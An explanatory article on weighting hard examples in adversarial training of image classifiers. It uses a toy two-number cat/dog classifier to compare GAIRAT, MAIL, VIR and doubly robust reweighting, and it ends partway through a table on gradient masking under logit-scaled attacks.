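# Weighting Hard Examples More Heavily in Adversarial Training

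## What is adversarial training, and what makes an example hard?

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. Small changes to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. An input altered this way, within a small limit, is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples as the network learns and trains it on them, with their correct labels, instead of on the original photographs.

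Ordinary adversarial training weights every image equally, but some newer methods don't. Some give the loss on hard examples more weight, some stop using computation on easy ones, and a few, such as hard adversarial example mining (HAM), do both. A "hard" example is roughly one that an attack can easily make the model misclassify, but researchers measure hardness in several ways, and these measures give conflicting results for one kind of example in particular.

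### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the only classes are cat and dog. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which is 4x₁ for cat and 4x₂ for dog. For the picture (0.7, 0.45), the logits are 2.8 and 1.8. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is 1 here, so the probability of cat is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is 0.31 if the picture is a cat and 1.31 if it is a dog.

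The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, here the line x₁ = x₂. An example's margin is its distance from that boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. An attacker who may change both numbers at once can reach the line from (0.7, 0.45) by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.125 each, so the margin is 0.125.

If the attacker has a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), of 0.1 per number, the most damaging change moves the picture to (0.6, 0.55). The probability of cat falls to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60, but the model still answers cat. With the same budget, the attacker could make the model mistake a cat with a margin below 0.1 for a dog.

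Real images differ mainly in scale. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers, and the common budget lets each colour value change by up to 8/255. A deep network's decision boundary also can't be read off from a formula, so finding the worst change within the budget requires a search.

### The min-max objective and its price

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as two nested problems. Over a training set of n examples it reads:

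minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct label, and S is the set of changes the budget allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change δᵢ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case loss.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

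xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. The sign function keeps only whether to raise or lower each pixel, α sets the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. On the toy classifier with α = 0.025, each step subtracts 0.025 from x₁ and adds 0.025 to x₂, so the picture reaches the edge of the budget after four steps. One larger step, known as the fast gradient sign method, would work equally well there because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the attack takes many small steps.

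PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, but experimental evidence suggests it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The computation needed for adversarial training grows with the number of attack steps. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient, which is about as much computation as a whole update in ordinary training. With K attack steps, one update takes K + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the total at roughly K times the computation of ordinary training, with K usually between 7 and 20. Most of that computation is spent attacking images, many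 of which the network will still classify correctly after the attack.

### Two things that go wrong

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under a specified attack, and robust error is the share it misclassifies. Standard accuracy and standard error are the same quantities on unaltered images. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so AutoAttack, an ensemble of complementary attacks, has become the usual check.

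Adversarial training often makes a network less robust on test images if it runs too long, a problem called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found a robust test error of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training the error had risen to 51.4%, although the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Ordinary training on clean images seldom overfits in this way. Rice and colleagues found no other single regularisation method that worked better than stopping training early.

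Adversarial training can also leave some classes much less robust than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, used the name robust fairness for the problem of getting similar accuracy and robustness in every class. Their adversarially trained model had an average robust error of 56.4% on CIFAR-10, with 34.3% for cars and 82.4% for cats. The dataset is balanced, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the gap. They divided robust error into standard error, for images the model gets wrong even when clean, and boundary error, for images it gets right when clean but wrong under attack. Both were higher for cats (32.8 and 49.6 points) than for cars (6.1 and 28.2 points).

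Their explanation starts from a linear classifier and two classes of equal size, one compact and one spread out. Minimising robust error moves the boundary towards the spread-out class, which was already harder, so errors increase in that class and decrease in the compact one. The pattern still appears in *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), which scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models class by class and found that cat was the weakest class in 76% of them. The more robust models tended to have larger gaps between classes.

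### Giving each example a weight

Both troubles make the equal treatment of examples look less innocent. The general form of the alternative keeps the attack as it was and changes only the sum:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ wᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here wᵢ is the instance weight of example i, and δᵢ is the change that the attack found for it. If every wᵢ equals 1/n, this is ordinary adversarial training. Because the weights sum to one, raising one means lowering others. For example, in a batch of four, doubling the weights of two examples relative to the other two gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A weight of zero removes an example from the update. Early dropping also skips the rest of that example's attack.

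Cross-entropy already favours hard examples without explicit weights, and adversarial training strengthens this effect. In the toy classifier, an example's gradient on the correct class's logit has size 1 minus the probability of that class. This is 0.06 for a clean cat at (0.9, 0.2) and 0.27 for a clean cat at (0.7, 0.45). Under attack, the figures rise to 0.12 and 0.45, so the gap grows from 0.21 to 0.33. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version of this for a two-class linear model. The attack widens the gap in gradient size between an example near the decision boundary and one farther away, provided that the nearer one starts on the correct side and the attack budget is smaller than the average of their two distances from the boundary.

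*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method GAIRAT, gives two arguments for weighting hard examples even more heavily. The first is that more and more images become safe as training proceeds, and many weak pulls can add up to more than a few strong ones. Ninety attacked cats pulling at 0.12 each outweigh ten pulling at 0.57 each, by 10.8 to 5.7. The second is that a network with too little capacity to fit every example should use what it has on the ones that shape the boundary. Even a network that easily fits every clean training image can be far from fitting all the attacked versions after 100 epochs (passes through the training set), because it has to get a whole neighbourhood right around each image. The second argument is plausible, but it assumes that the network can fit the examples near the boundary in a way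 that carries over to new images, which later work disputes.

### Where hard example mining comes from

The idea of focusing on hard examples is much older than adversarial training. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose boundary has the widest possible margin between classes. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position, so training can use a small subset of the data. The algorithm fits the classifier to a working set, removes examples that are correctly classified and outside the margin, adds examples that violate the margin, and repeats. For support vector machines, this procedure provably reaches the same solution as training on all the examples.

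*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the training data even under attack, adversarial training of a linear classifier ends up at that same widest-margin boundary. So the hardest examples again determine the boundary completely. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

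Computer vision took up the approach because an object detector must label thousands of regions in a picture, and nearly all of them are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) cites ratios of 70 background regions to one object in newer systems and up to 100,000 to one in older ones. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio dealt with this imbalance in face detection by adding to the training set the background patches that their detector had mistaken for faces. They alternated between freezing the model to search for mistakes and training it on the mistakes they found. That was too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of small updates.

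Online hard example mining shortens the loop to a single update. The network computes the loss on all roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images, removes near-duplicates, and trains on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, this raised mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, from 67.2% to 69.9%. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether easy regions could be kept without harm, since their losses are small. Training on batches of 2,048 regions, easy ones included, with a retuned learning rate reached 68.7%. Using more regions therefore accounted for a little over half of the gain, and the remaining 1.2 points required leaving out the easy ones.

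Researchers adopted hard example mining in adversarial training because it had worked in other tasks and because it could save computation. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2023) give the first reason in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, which introduced HAM. Hua and colleagues reasoned from support vector machines and detectors that a small subset of images might matter most for robustness, in which case an attack that needs less computation would be enough for the rest.

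The analogy is imperfect because CIFAR-10 has no vast background class. Its imbalance is between images that attacks can and cannot break. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust models of one modest size (ResNet-18) by six methods. All 60 classified the same 21,899 of the 50,000 training images correctly and the same 5,217 incorrectly. That ratio is about four to one, far below 70 to one. However, an easy image takes far more computation here than an easy region does in detection, because each image goes through a full attack.

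### Four ways to measure hardness

One measure of difficulty is the number of PGD steps an attack needs to push an example across the model's decision boundary. GAIRAT uses this count, assigning zero to an image that the model misclassifies even when clean and the maximum to one that it still classifies correctly after every step. Counting the steps takes almost no extra computation because the attack has to run anyway. The simplest definitions of easy and hard also rely on this count. An example is easy if the current model still classifies it correctly after a given number of steps, and hard if the model misclassifies it within that number.

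Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticized step counts for two reasons. A ten-step attack gives only eleven possible values, and the top value includes both images that are thoroughly safe and images that barely withstood the attack. The count also depends on the path the attack takes, so the same image can look robust under one attack and not under another. In one of their cases, standard PGD stalled after about 14 steps and had still not caused a misclassification by step 50, while a version with momentum and a better choice of step size caused one at step 15.

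Wang and colleagues instead proposed using the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable incorrect class. This gap varies continuously from −1 to 1. A large positive gap means the example is safe, a small positive gap means it is close to the decision boundary, and a negative gap means the prediction is wrong. The gap can be computed on either the clean image or the attacked one.

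Online hard example mining uses an even simpler measure, ranking examples by their current loss. With two classes, this gives the same order as the probability gap, but with more classes the order can differ. If the correct class has probability 0.4, the loss is 0.92 whether one other class has the remaining 0.6 or two others have 0.3 each. The gap is −0.2 in the first case, where the model is wrong, and +0.1 in the second, where it is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a further problem with using loss in adversarial training, which they call the blocking effect. A model trained on loss-maximising inputs becomes good at preventing large losses, so its losses bunch together and separate important examples from unimportant ones less well.

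All three of these measures use only the current model, whereas the last one covers the whole of training. Liu and colleagues average an example's loss under attack over every epoch, then score its difficulty as the share of training examples with a higher average, counting ties as half. A score near 0 therefore marks the hardest examples and a score near 1 the easiest. Lee and colleagues similarly count how often the model gets an example wrong during training. Examples that score as hard on such a measure are persistently hard. Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabeled images among the hardest in CIFAR-10.

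Researchers have not settled whether persistent hardness belongs to the image or to the model. Liu and colleagues report that architecture hardly changes their score, and treat it as a property of the image for a given type of attack. Lee and Chung found that the set of images that every model gets wrong shrinks from 8,979 for a small network to 1,559 for a large one, and concluded that hardness depends on the model. The two findings may be compatible, since the first concerns how images rank by difficulty and the second concerns how many are misclassified. A larger network could classify more images correctly without changing their order of difficulty.

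### Four examples on the same scales

This example uses four invented pictures, all labeled cat, and the earlier toy classifier. The attack has a budget of 0.1 and takes four steps of 0.025.

| Example | Picture | Margin | Steps to cross | Probability gap, clean | Probability gap, attacked | Loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.35 | not within 4 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
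| Barely safe under attack | (0.7, 0.45) | 0.125 | not within 4 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Beaten by the attack | (0.6, 0.475) | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.24 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Wrong before any attack | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.3 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.92 | 3.24 |

The first three rows rank in the same order in every column, except that the first two have the same step count. The third is a boundary example in the strict sense, because the model classifies it correctly when it is clean but incorrectly when it is attacked.

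If "hard" means near the boundary, the fourth picture is barely hard, because it lies 0.3 away, almost as far as the safe cat, though on the wrong side. But by current loss it is the hardest by a wide margin, and under equal weights it accounts for two thirds of the four pictures' total loss. The step count also ranks it hardest, but it also assigns zero steps to a picture at (0.48, 0.5), which the model only just misclassifies and whose loss under attack is 1.23.

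Ranking an example by average loss requires its losses from earlier epochs. Suppose a picture labelled "cat" now has a loss of about 3.2. If it really shows a dog, its loss has probably stayed near 3 throughout training, and it is persistently hard. If it is an ordinary cat whose loss was 0.5 for nine epochs and rose only after the latest update, its average over the ten epochs is 0.77. That is lower than the average for another cat picture that the attack fools, with a loss of 0.85 in every epoch.

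Published methods differ just as widely on how to treat images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. GAIRAT gives them large weights, although Zhang and colleagues allow that one might discard those far on the wrong side of the decision boundary as outliers. Wang and colleagues give their largest weights to images with negative probability gaps. Hua and colleagues class every image misclassified when clean as an outlier and give it the fewest attack steps, reasoning that a model that fails on the clean image doesn't need a harder version. A large weight might correct the network's error on the misplaced cat, but on the mislabeled dog it would train the network harder on a mistake.

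## How can an example's weight be set by its distance from the decision boundary?

Researchers can't directly measure how far an image lies from a deep network's decision boundary, so they use stand-ins such as the number of attack steps, probability gaps and losses. They must also choose a function that turns the stand-in into a weight, and this can matter as much as the choice of stand-in. For example, two methods may both rank one cat image as harder than another, but one may give it twice the weight and the other fifty times the weight.

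### GAIRAT: counting attack steps

GAIRAT, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021, counts PGD steps. For each batch of images, it works like this:

1. Start the attack on each image with a count, κ (kappa), of zero.
2. Before each attack step, check the model's prediction. If it is still correct, add one to κ. Then take the step. Continue until the attack has taken all K steps, usually ten.
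3. Turn κ into a raw weight between 0 and 1.
4. Divide each raw weight by the total for the batch.
5. Multiply each attacked image's loss by its weight, add up the results and update the network.

A count of 3 means that the third step pushed the image over the boundary. An image that the model gets wrong before any attack has a count of 0. The raw weight is:

w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

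The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The expression inside it falls from λ + 5 when κ is 0 to λ − 5 when κ is K, so the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Changing λ (lambda) shifts the curve sideways. An image gets half the maximum weight if it lasts five steps out of ten with λ = 0, or four with λ = −1.

The toy classifier, with logits of 4x₁ for cat and 4x₂ for dog, shows how steep this is. Suppose the attack has its usual budget of 0.1 but takes ten steps of 0.01. The table treats the four earlier cats and a fifth at (0.55, 0.5), very close to the boundary, as a whole batch.

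| Cat | Picture | Count κ | Raw weight, λ = 0 | Share of batch, λ = 0 | Share of batch, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.99995 | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| Very near the boundary | (0.55, 0.5) | 3 | 0.982 | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Beaten by the attack | (0.6, 0.475) | 7 | 0.018 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Barely safe under attack | (0.7, 0.45) | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% | 0.0003% |
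| Safe | (0.9, 0.2) | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% | 0.0003% |

The function gives nearly full weight to images with counts of 0 to 3, very little to images with counts of 7 or more, and intermediate weights only to those in between. GAIRAT never formally drops an easy image, but it comes close. With λ = 0, about 400 images that withstand all ten steps have the same total weight as one that is misclassified at the seventh.

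Zhang and colleagues also tried a gentler function, the straight line w = 1 − κ/(K + 1), which would give the five cats 44%, 32%, 16%, 4% and 4% of the weight. They preferred the tanh curve because it gave higher robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, but they describe which function is best as an open question.

Step 4 makes an image's weight depend on the rest of its batch. If every image in a batch withstands all ten attack steps, the raw weights are tiny but equal, so each image counts as much as it would in ordinary adversarial training. If one of those images had a count of 0 instead, it would get almost all the weight.

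### Why reweighting starts late

Early in training, the decision boundary is more or less arbitrary, so an image's distance from it isn't very informative. GAIRAT therefore weights all images equally during an initial burn-in period. This period lasted 30 of 100 epochs in Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 runs with ResNet-18, and 60 of 120 for a larger network.

In both cases, reweighting began when the learning rate first dropped. In ordinary adversarial training, the number of images that withstood the attack jumped at that point and then kept rising, so the balance between easy and hard images shifted.

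The length of the burn-in also controls how strongly the weighting affects training. With a shorter burn-in, Zhang and colleagues got more robustness against PGD and slightly lower accuracy on clean images. With a longer one, the results moved towards those of ordinary adversarial training, which is equivalent to a burn-in that lasts for the whole of training.

### What a step count misses

Wang and colleagues objected that step counts are coarse and depend on the attack's path. GAIRAT's procedure makes the coarseness slightly worse, because it checks the prediction before each step and so never checks the picture that the last step produces. In a ten-step attack with steps of 0.01, a cat picture with a margin of 0.095 would still be classified correctly after nine steps and misclassified after the tenth. It would get a count of 10 and the smallest possible weight, even though the finished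 attack had fooled the model.

A larger problem is that the weight depends on the attack's step size. Zhang and colleagues usually set each step to about a quarter of the budget, which would be 0.025 on the toy classifier. A ten-step attack with that step size pushes the "beaten" cat over the boundary at its third step instead of its seventh. The raw weight rises from 0.018 to 0.982, even though the classifier, the picture, the budget and the final attacked picture are all the same.

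Zhang and colleagues point out that the count represents distance only when multiplied by the step size. For this cat, the product is 0.07 with small steps and 0.075 with large ones, both close to its true margin of 0.0625. But the weight formula uses κ/K, which leaves out the step size, so its constants suit a particular attack, and anyone who changes the attack should probably retune them.

### MAIL: comparing probabilities

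Wang and colleagues replaced the count with the gap in probability between the correct class and the most probable wrong one. They call this gap a probabilistic margin (PM), and their method margin-aware instance reweighting learning, or MAIL. They defined three versions:

- The clean margin is the gap on the unaltered image.
- The attacked margin is the gap on the attacked image.
- The difference margin is the correct class's probability on the clean image minus its probability at the step where the attack first succeeds, or at the last step if it never does.

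Wang and colleagues mostly set the third version aside because it runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 and has a similar meaning to the clean margin. The toy classifier suggests a more serious problem. The attack lowers the safe cat's probability by 0.06, from 0.94 to 0.88, before running out of steps. It lowers the beaten cat's probability by 0.14 by the seventh step, which pushes that cat over the boundary. A smaller margin is supposed to mean a more vulnerable image, so the safe cat looks more vulnerable than the beaten one. The point at which the third version is measured also still depends on a step count.

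The other two versions gave similar results, but the attacked margin did slightly better, so Wang and colleagues used it for their main experiments. It depends on where an attack ends, not on the route it takes to get there, so an attack that stalls early will still make an image look safer than it is. Only the clean margin is measured without an attack.

MAIL's raw weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ · (PM − β)))

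This is another falling S-shaped curve. An image whose margin equals β (beta) gets a raw weight of one half, and γ (gamma) sets how steeply the weight falls around that point. MAIL then rescales the weights to average 1 within the batch, which affects their proportions the same way as GAIRAT's division. MAIL's burn-in lasts 74 epochs, again until the first drop in the learning rate.

Wang and colleagues used γ = 10 and β = −0.5 for ordinary adversarial training, and γ = 2 and β = 0 for TRADES, a variant described below. The next table shows both settings applied to the five cats.

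| Cat | Attacked margin | Share of batch, γ = 10, β = −0.5 | Share of batch, γ = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | −0.92 | 87.4% | 31.9% |
| Very near the boundary | −0.29 | 9.8% | 23.7% |
| Beaten by the attack | −0.15 | 2.6% | 21.2% |
| Barely safe under attack | 0.10 | 0.2% | 16.6% |
| Safe | 0.76 | 0.0003% | 6.6% |

MAIL gives different weights to the two cats that GAIRAT weights equally. Under the first setting, the barely safe cat gets several hundred times the weight of the safe one, although both get a tiny share of the total weight.

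The first setting also weakens the idea that MAIL favours images near the boundary, because it gives the most weight to images that the model misclassifies by a wide margin after the attack. An image that ends up exactly on the boundary has a margin of 0 and a raw weight of only 0.007. A raw weight of one half requires a margin of −0.5, which with two classes means a probability of 0.25 for the correct class and 0.75 for the wrong one. The setting is less odd given that the attack can move an image from just inside the boundary to well beyond it.

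It isn't clear how much the continuous scale helps. Wang and colleagues also tested a version with only two weights, 0.8 for images at or below a threshold margin and 0.2 for the rest. Combined with TRADES, this version reached 50.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for the smooth curve. If two levels work nearly as well as a continuum, the coarseness of GAIRAT's eleven levels was probably not its main weakness. Its poor measurement or extremely steep weight function may have mattered more.

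### Which loss to multiply

Ordinary adversarial training has only one loss to weight, but TRADES has two. The first is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and the second is a penalty on how much the attack changes the model's predicted probabilities. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are the same. For clean probabilities p and attacked probabilities q, it is the sum over classes of p · ln(p/q).

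In the TRADES version of GAIRAT, Zhang and colleagues multiply the clean loss by their weights, reasoning that the attack in TRADES doesn't use the label. In the TRADES version of MAIL, Wang and colleagues multiply the penalty instead. GAIRAT's weights therefore place more emphasis on classifying vulnerable images correctly when they are clean, while MAIL's place more emphasis on keeping the model's predictions on them stable under attack. Zhang and colleagues saw little effect when they applied their own weights to a similar penalty in another method, MART. Because the two TRADES versions weight different parts of the loss, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using step counts rather than probabilities.

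### Adding the effect of the attack

MAIL's attacked margin shows where an image sits relative to the decision boundary after an attack, but not how confident the model was before it. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, argued that both matter. Cats and dogs, for example, share many features, so a model tends to be less sure of them even in unaltered images. An attack then removes some of the remaining evidence, which Fakorede and colleagues call information loss, and it removes more from some images than from others.

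Their method, VIR, multiplies a score for each of these and adds a constant:

w = α · e^(−γ · p) · KL(clean predictions, attacked predictions) + β

Here p is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The exponential is large when the model is unsure or wrong, and the KL divergence is large when the attack changes the predictions a lot. The constant β sets a minimum weight, so easy images always keep some influence. The letters α, β and γ have different meanings here than elsewhere. For ordinary adversarial training, Fakorede and colleagues chose α = 7, γ = 10 and β = 0.007 by trial and error. They began reweighting at epoch 76 of 115.

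| Cat | Clean probability of cat | KL divergence | Raw weight | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 67.9% |
| Very near the boundary | 0.55 | 0.079 | 0.0093 | 9.4% |
| Beaten by the attack | 0.62 | 0.078 | 0.0081 | 8.2% |
| Barely safe under attack | 0.73 | 0.070 | 0.0073 | 7.4% |
| Safe | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.0070 | 7.1% |

Without the minimum weight, the safe cat's share would fall from 7.1% to 0.02%, and the first cat's would rise to 94%. Fakorede and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL do badly against stronger attacks because they give easy images almost no influence. In their tests, removing the minimum raised VIR's accuracy under PGD and lowered it under AutoAttack, which fits that explanation.

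The two scores partly offset each other for badly misclassified images. A cat at (0.1, 0.9) is further on the dog side of the boundary than the one at (0.2, 0.8), so its first score is higher. But the model already gives "dog" such a high probability that the attack can change little, and the KL divergence is only half as large. The raw weight is therefore 0.052, lower than the other cat's 0.067. None of the other weight functions so far decreases again as an image becomes more badly misclassified.

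VIR's published algorithm is also unusual in not rescaling the weights within a batch. On the toy cats, every weight drops from 1 during burn-in to below 0.07 afterwards, which shrinks the total loss as well as changing each image's share of it. In a real network, this would make the updates smaller just after the learning rate has fallen by a factor of ten. Some of VIR's effect could come from these smaller updates rather than from which images it weights more heavily.

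### Deriving the weights from a worst case

The three methods so far start from an intuition about which images matter and then pick a curve to match. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted the weights to follow from the objective, so they used distributionally robust optimisation in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set, while distributionally robust training minimises the weighted average loss under the worst reweighting that stays reasonably close to equal weights.

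If ℓᵢ is the loss on the attacked version of example i, the objective is:

minimise over θ, maximise over w: Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ) − r · Σᵢ wᵢ · ln(n · wᵢ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

The method chooses the weights that make the total as large as possible. The second sum is the KL divergence between those weights and equal ones, so it penalizes favouring some examples over others, and r sets the strength of the penalty. The result is "doubly robust" because the network is trained against both the worst change to each image and the worst weighting of the images.

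For a fixed network, the opponent's best choice has an exact formula. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to each weight must be the same. That derivative is ℓᵢ − r · (ln(n · wᵢ) + 1). Setting it equal to a constant, solving for wᵢ and making the weights sum to one gives:

wᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ/r) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/r)

This is the softmax function again, applied to losses instead of logits. The ratio between two weights is e^(d/r), where d is the difference in their losses. If one image's loss is 1 higher than another's, its weight is 1.1 times as large at r = 10, 2.7 times at r = 1 and about 22,000 times at r = 0.1. With cross-entropy loss and r = 1, the weight is proportional to 1 divided by the probability of the correct class.

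| Cat | Loss, attacked | Share, r = 10 | Share, r = 1 | Share, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 3.24 | 24.4% | 75.9% | nearly 100% |
| Very near the boundary | 1.04 | 19.6% | 8.4% | nearly 0 |
| Beaten by the attack | 0.85 | 19.3% | 7.0% | nearly 0 |
| Barely safe under attack | 0.60 | 18.8% | 5.4% | nearly 0 |
| Safe | 0.13 | 17.9% | 3.4% | nearly 0 |

Putting these weights back into the objective leaves a single quantity to minimise:

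r · ln[ (1/n) · Σᵢ e^(ℓᵢ/r) ]

For the five cats, this is 1.23 at r = 10, 1.91 at r = 1 and 3.08 at r = 0.1. The average loss is 1.17 and the largest is 3.24, so lowering r moves training from the average case towards the worst example. At r = 0, the opponent would put all the weight on that example. Sow and colleagues warn that this makes training unstable and usually hurts performance on new data.

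They gradually lower r instead of using a burn-in. Training lasts 60 epochs and starts with r = 10, which keeps the weights close to equal. They lower r to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50. The small final value also partly addresses the blocking effect, Zhang and colleagues' objection that losses bunch together in adversarial training. At r = 0.1, a difference of only 0.1 in loss still multiplies the weight by 2.7, but noise in the losses is magnified just as much.

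Training in batches makes the formula harder to compute, because its denominator covers the whole dataset. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) describes the straightforward approach of calculating the softmax within each batch. But then the hardest image in an easy batch can get as much weight as the hardest image in a difficult one. Sow and colleagues instead keep a running average of e^(ℓ/r) across batches and use it to scale each update.

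The method also accounts for how the attack changes as the network changes. This requires the attack's solution to vary smoothly, which it may not do if it sits at the edge of the perturbation budget. A penalty that grows without limit near the edge keeps the attacked image strictly inside.

Sow and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of the objective is zero. The other three methods lack this guarantee, but it concerns only optimisation and doesn't imply that the network will be robust. The theory also doesn't specify how to set r, so Sow and colleagues chose its schedule by trial and error on a held-out tenth of the training data.

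Many of the images with large weights look plausibly hard because they show only part of an object or have a confusing background, such as a picture labelled "deer" with a car behind the animal. Low-weight images tend to show a centred object against a clear background. On the CIFAR-10 test set, over 90% of cats had weights above 0.001, while about 70% of cars had weights below that. The method doesn't use class labels to set weights, but it still gives more weight to cats, the class on which adversarial training usually performs worst.

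*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same exponential weighting formula to language models in a method called Warden. Warden either learns the sharpness of the example weights along with the model's parameters or recalculates it at each update by solving a small optimisation problem, rather than following a fixed schedule.

### Close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it?

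All four methods give the most weight to the cat at (0.2, 0.8), although it is almost as far from the boundary as the safe cat. Their weights depend more on how far an example lies towards the wrong side than on how near it is to the boundary.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) instead uses true nearness to the boundary, on either side. It takes the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit on the clean image, ignores the sign, adds a small constant, and divides 1 by the result. It picks images at random in proportion to these numbers and creates adversarial examples only from those images. Leaving out the small constant, the first cat's chance in a single draw is 4.7%, about the same as the safe cat's 4.1%. The cat very near the boundary gets 57%, and the other two get 23% and 11%. If the first picture is really a mislabelled dog, this rule seldom picks it,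 whereas the other four methods give it the most weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels may therefore harm MAIL more than ordinary adversarial training.

Another approach keeps the loss weights equal and varies the attack. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives larger perturbation budgets to images that are naturally robust. This makes easy images harder instead of reducing their weight, so they still contribute to training.

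| Method | What it measures | When it measures it | Images wrong before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Number of PGD steps needed to cross the boundary | During the attack | Largest weight, the same for a near miss and a gross error |
| MAIL | Probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class | After the attack in the main version, before it in another | Large weight that levels off as the error grows |
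| VIR | Clean probability of the correct class, and the change in predictions under attack | Before and after the attack | Usually a large weight, but smaller if the attack has little left to change |
| Doubly robust reweighting | Loss on the attacked image | After the attack | Weight that grows exponentially with the loss |
| Margin-based data selection | Size of the gap between logits, ignoring its sign | Before the attack | High chance of selection near the boundary, low chance far from it |

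## Do the robustness gains hold up under stronger attacks?

Researchers first judged GAIRAT mainly by its accuracy under PGD, the same attack that generates its training images. A model can do well on that test because it is hard to fool or because its gradients misdirect the attack. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a model look more robust than it is, and GAIRAT turned out to have this problem.

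### Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed PGD only by multiplying the model's logits by a constant before applying softmax. They tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled model. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and 10 lowered GAIRAT's accuracy the most.

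The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD+ is a longer attack that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points and succeeds if the model misclassifies the image at any step. Friendly adversarial training trains on images only just past the decision boundary.

| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ | PGD, logits × 10 | PGD+, logits × 10 | Worst figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
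| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 46.08% | 52.61% | 49.96% | 46.08% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 45.80% | 68.63% | 69.30% | 45.80% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 50.32% | 43.89% | 43.27% | 43.27% |

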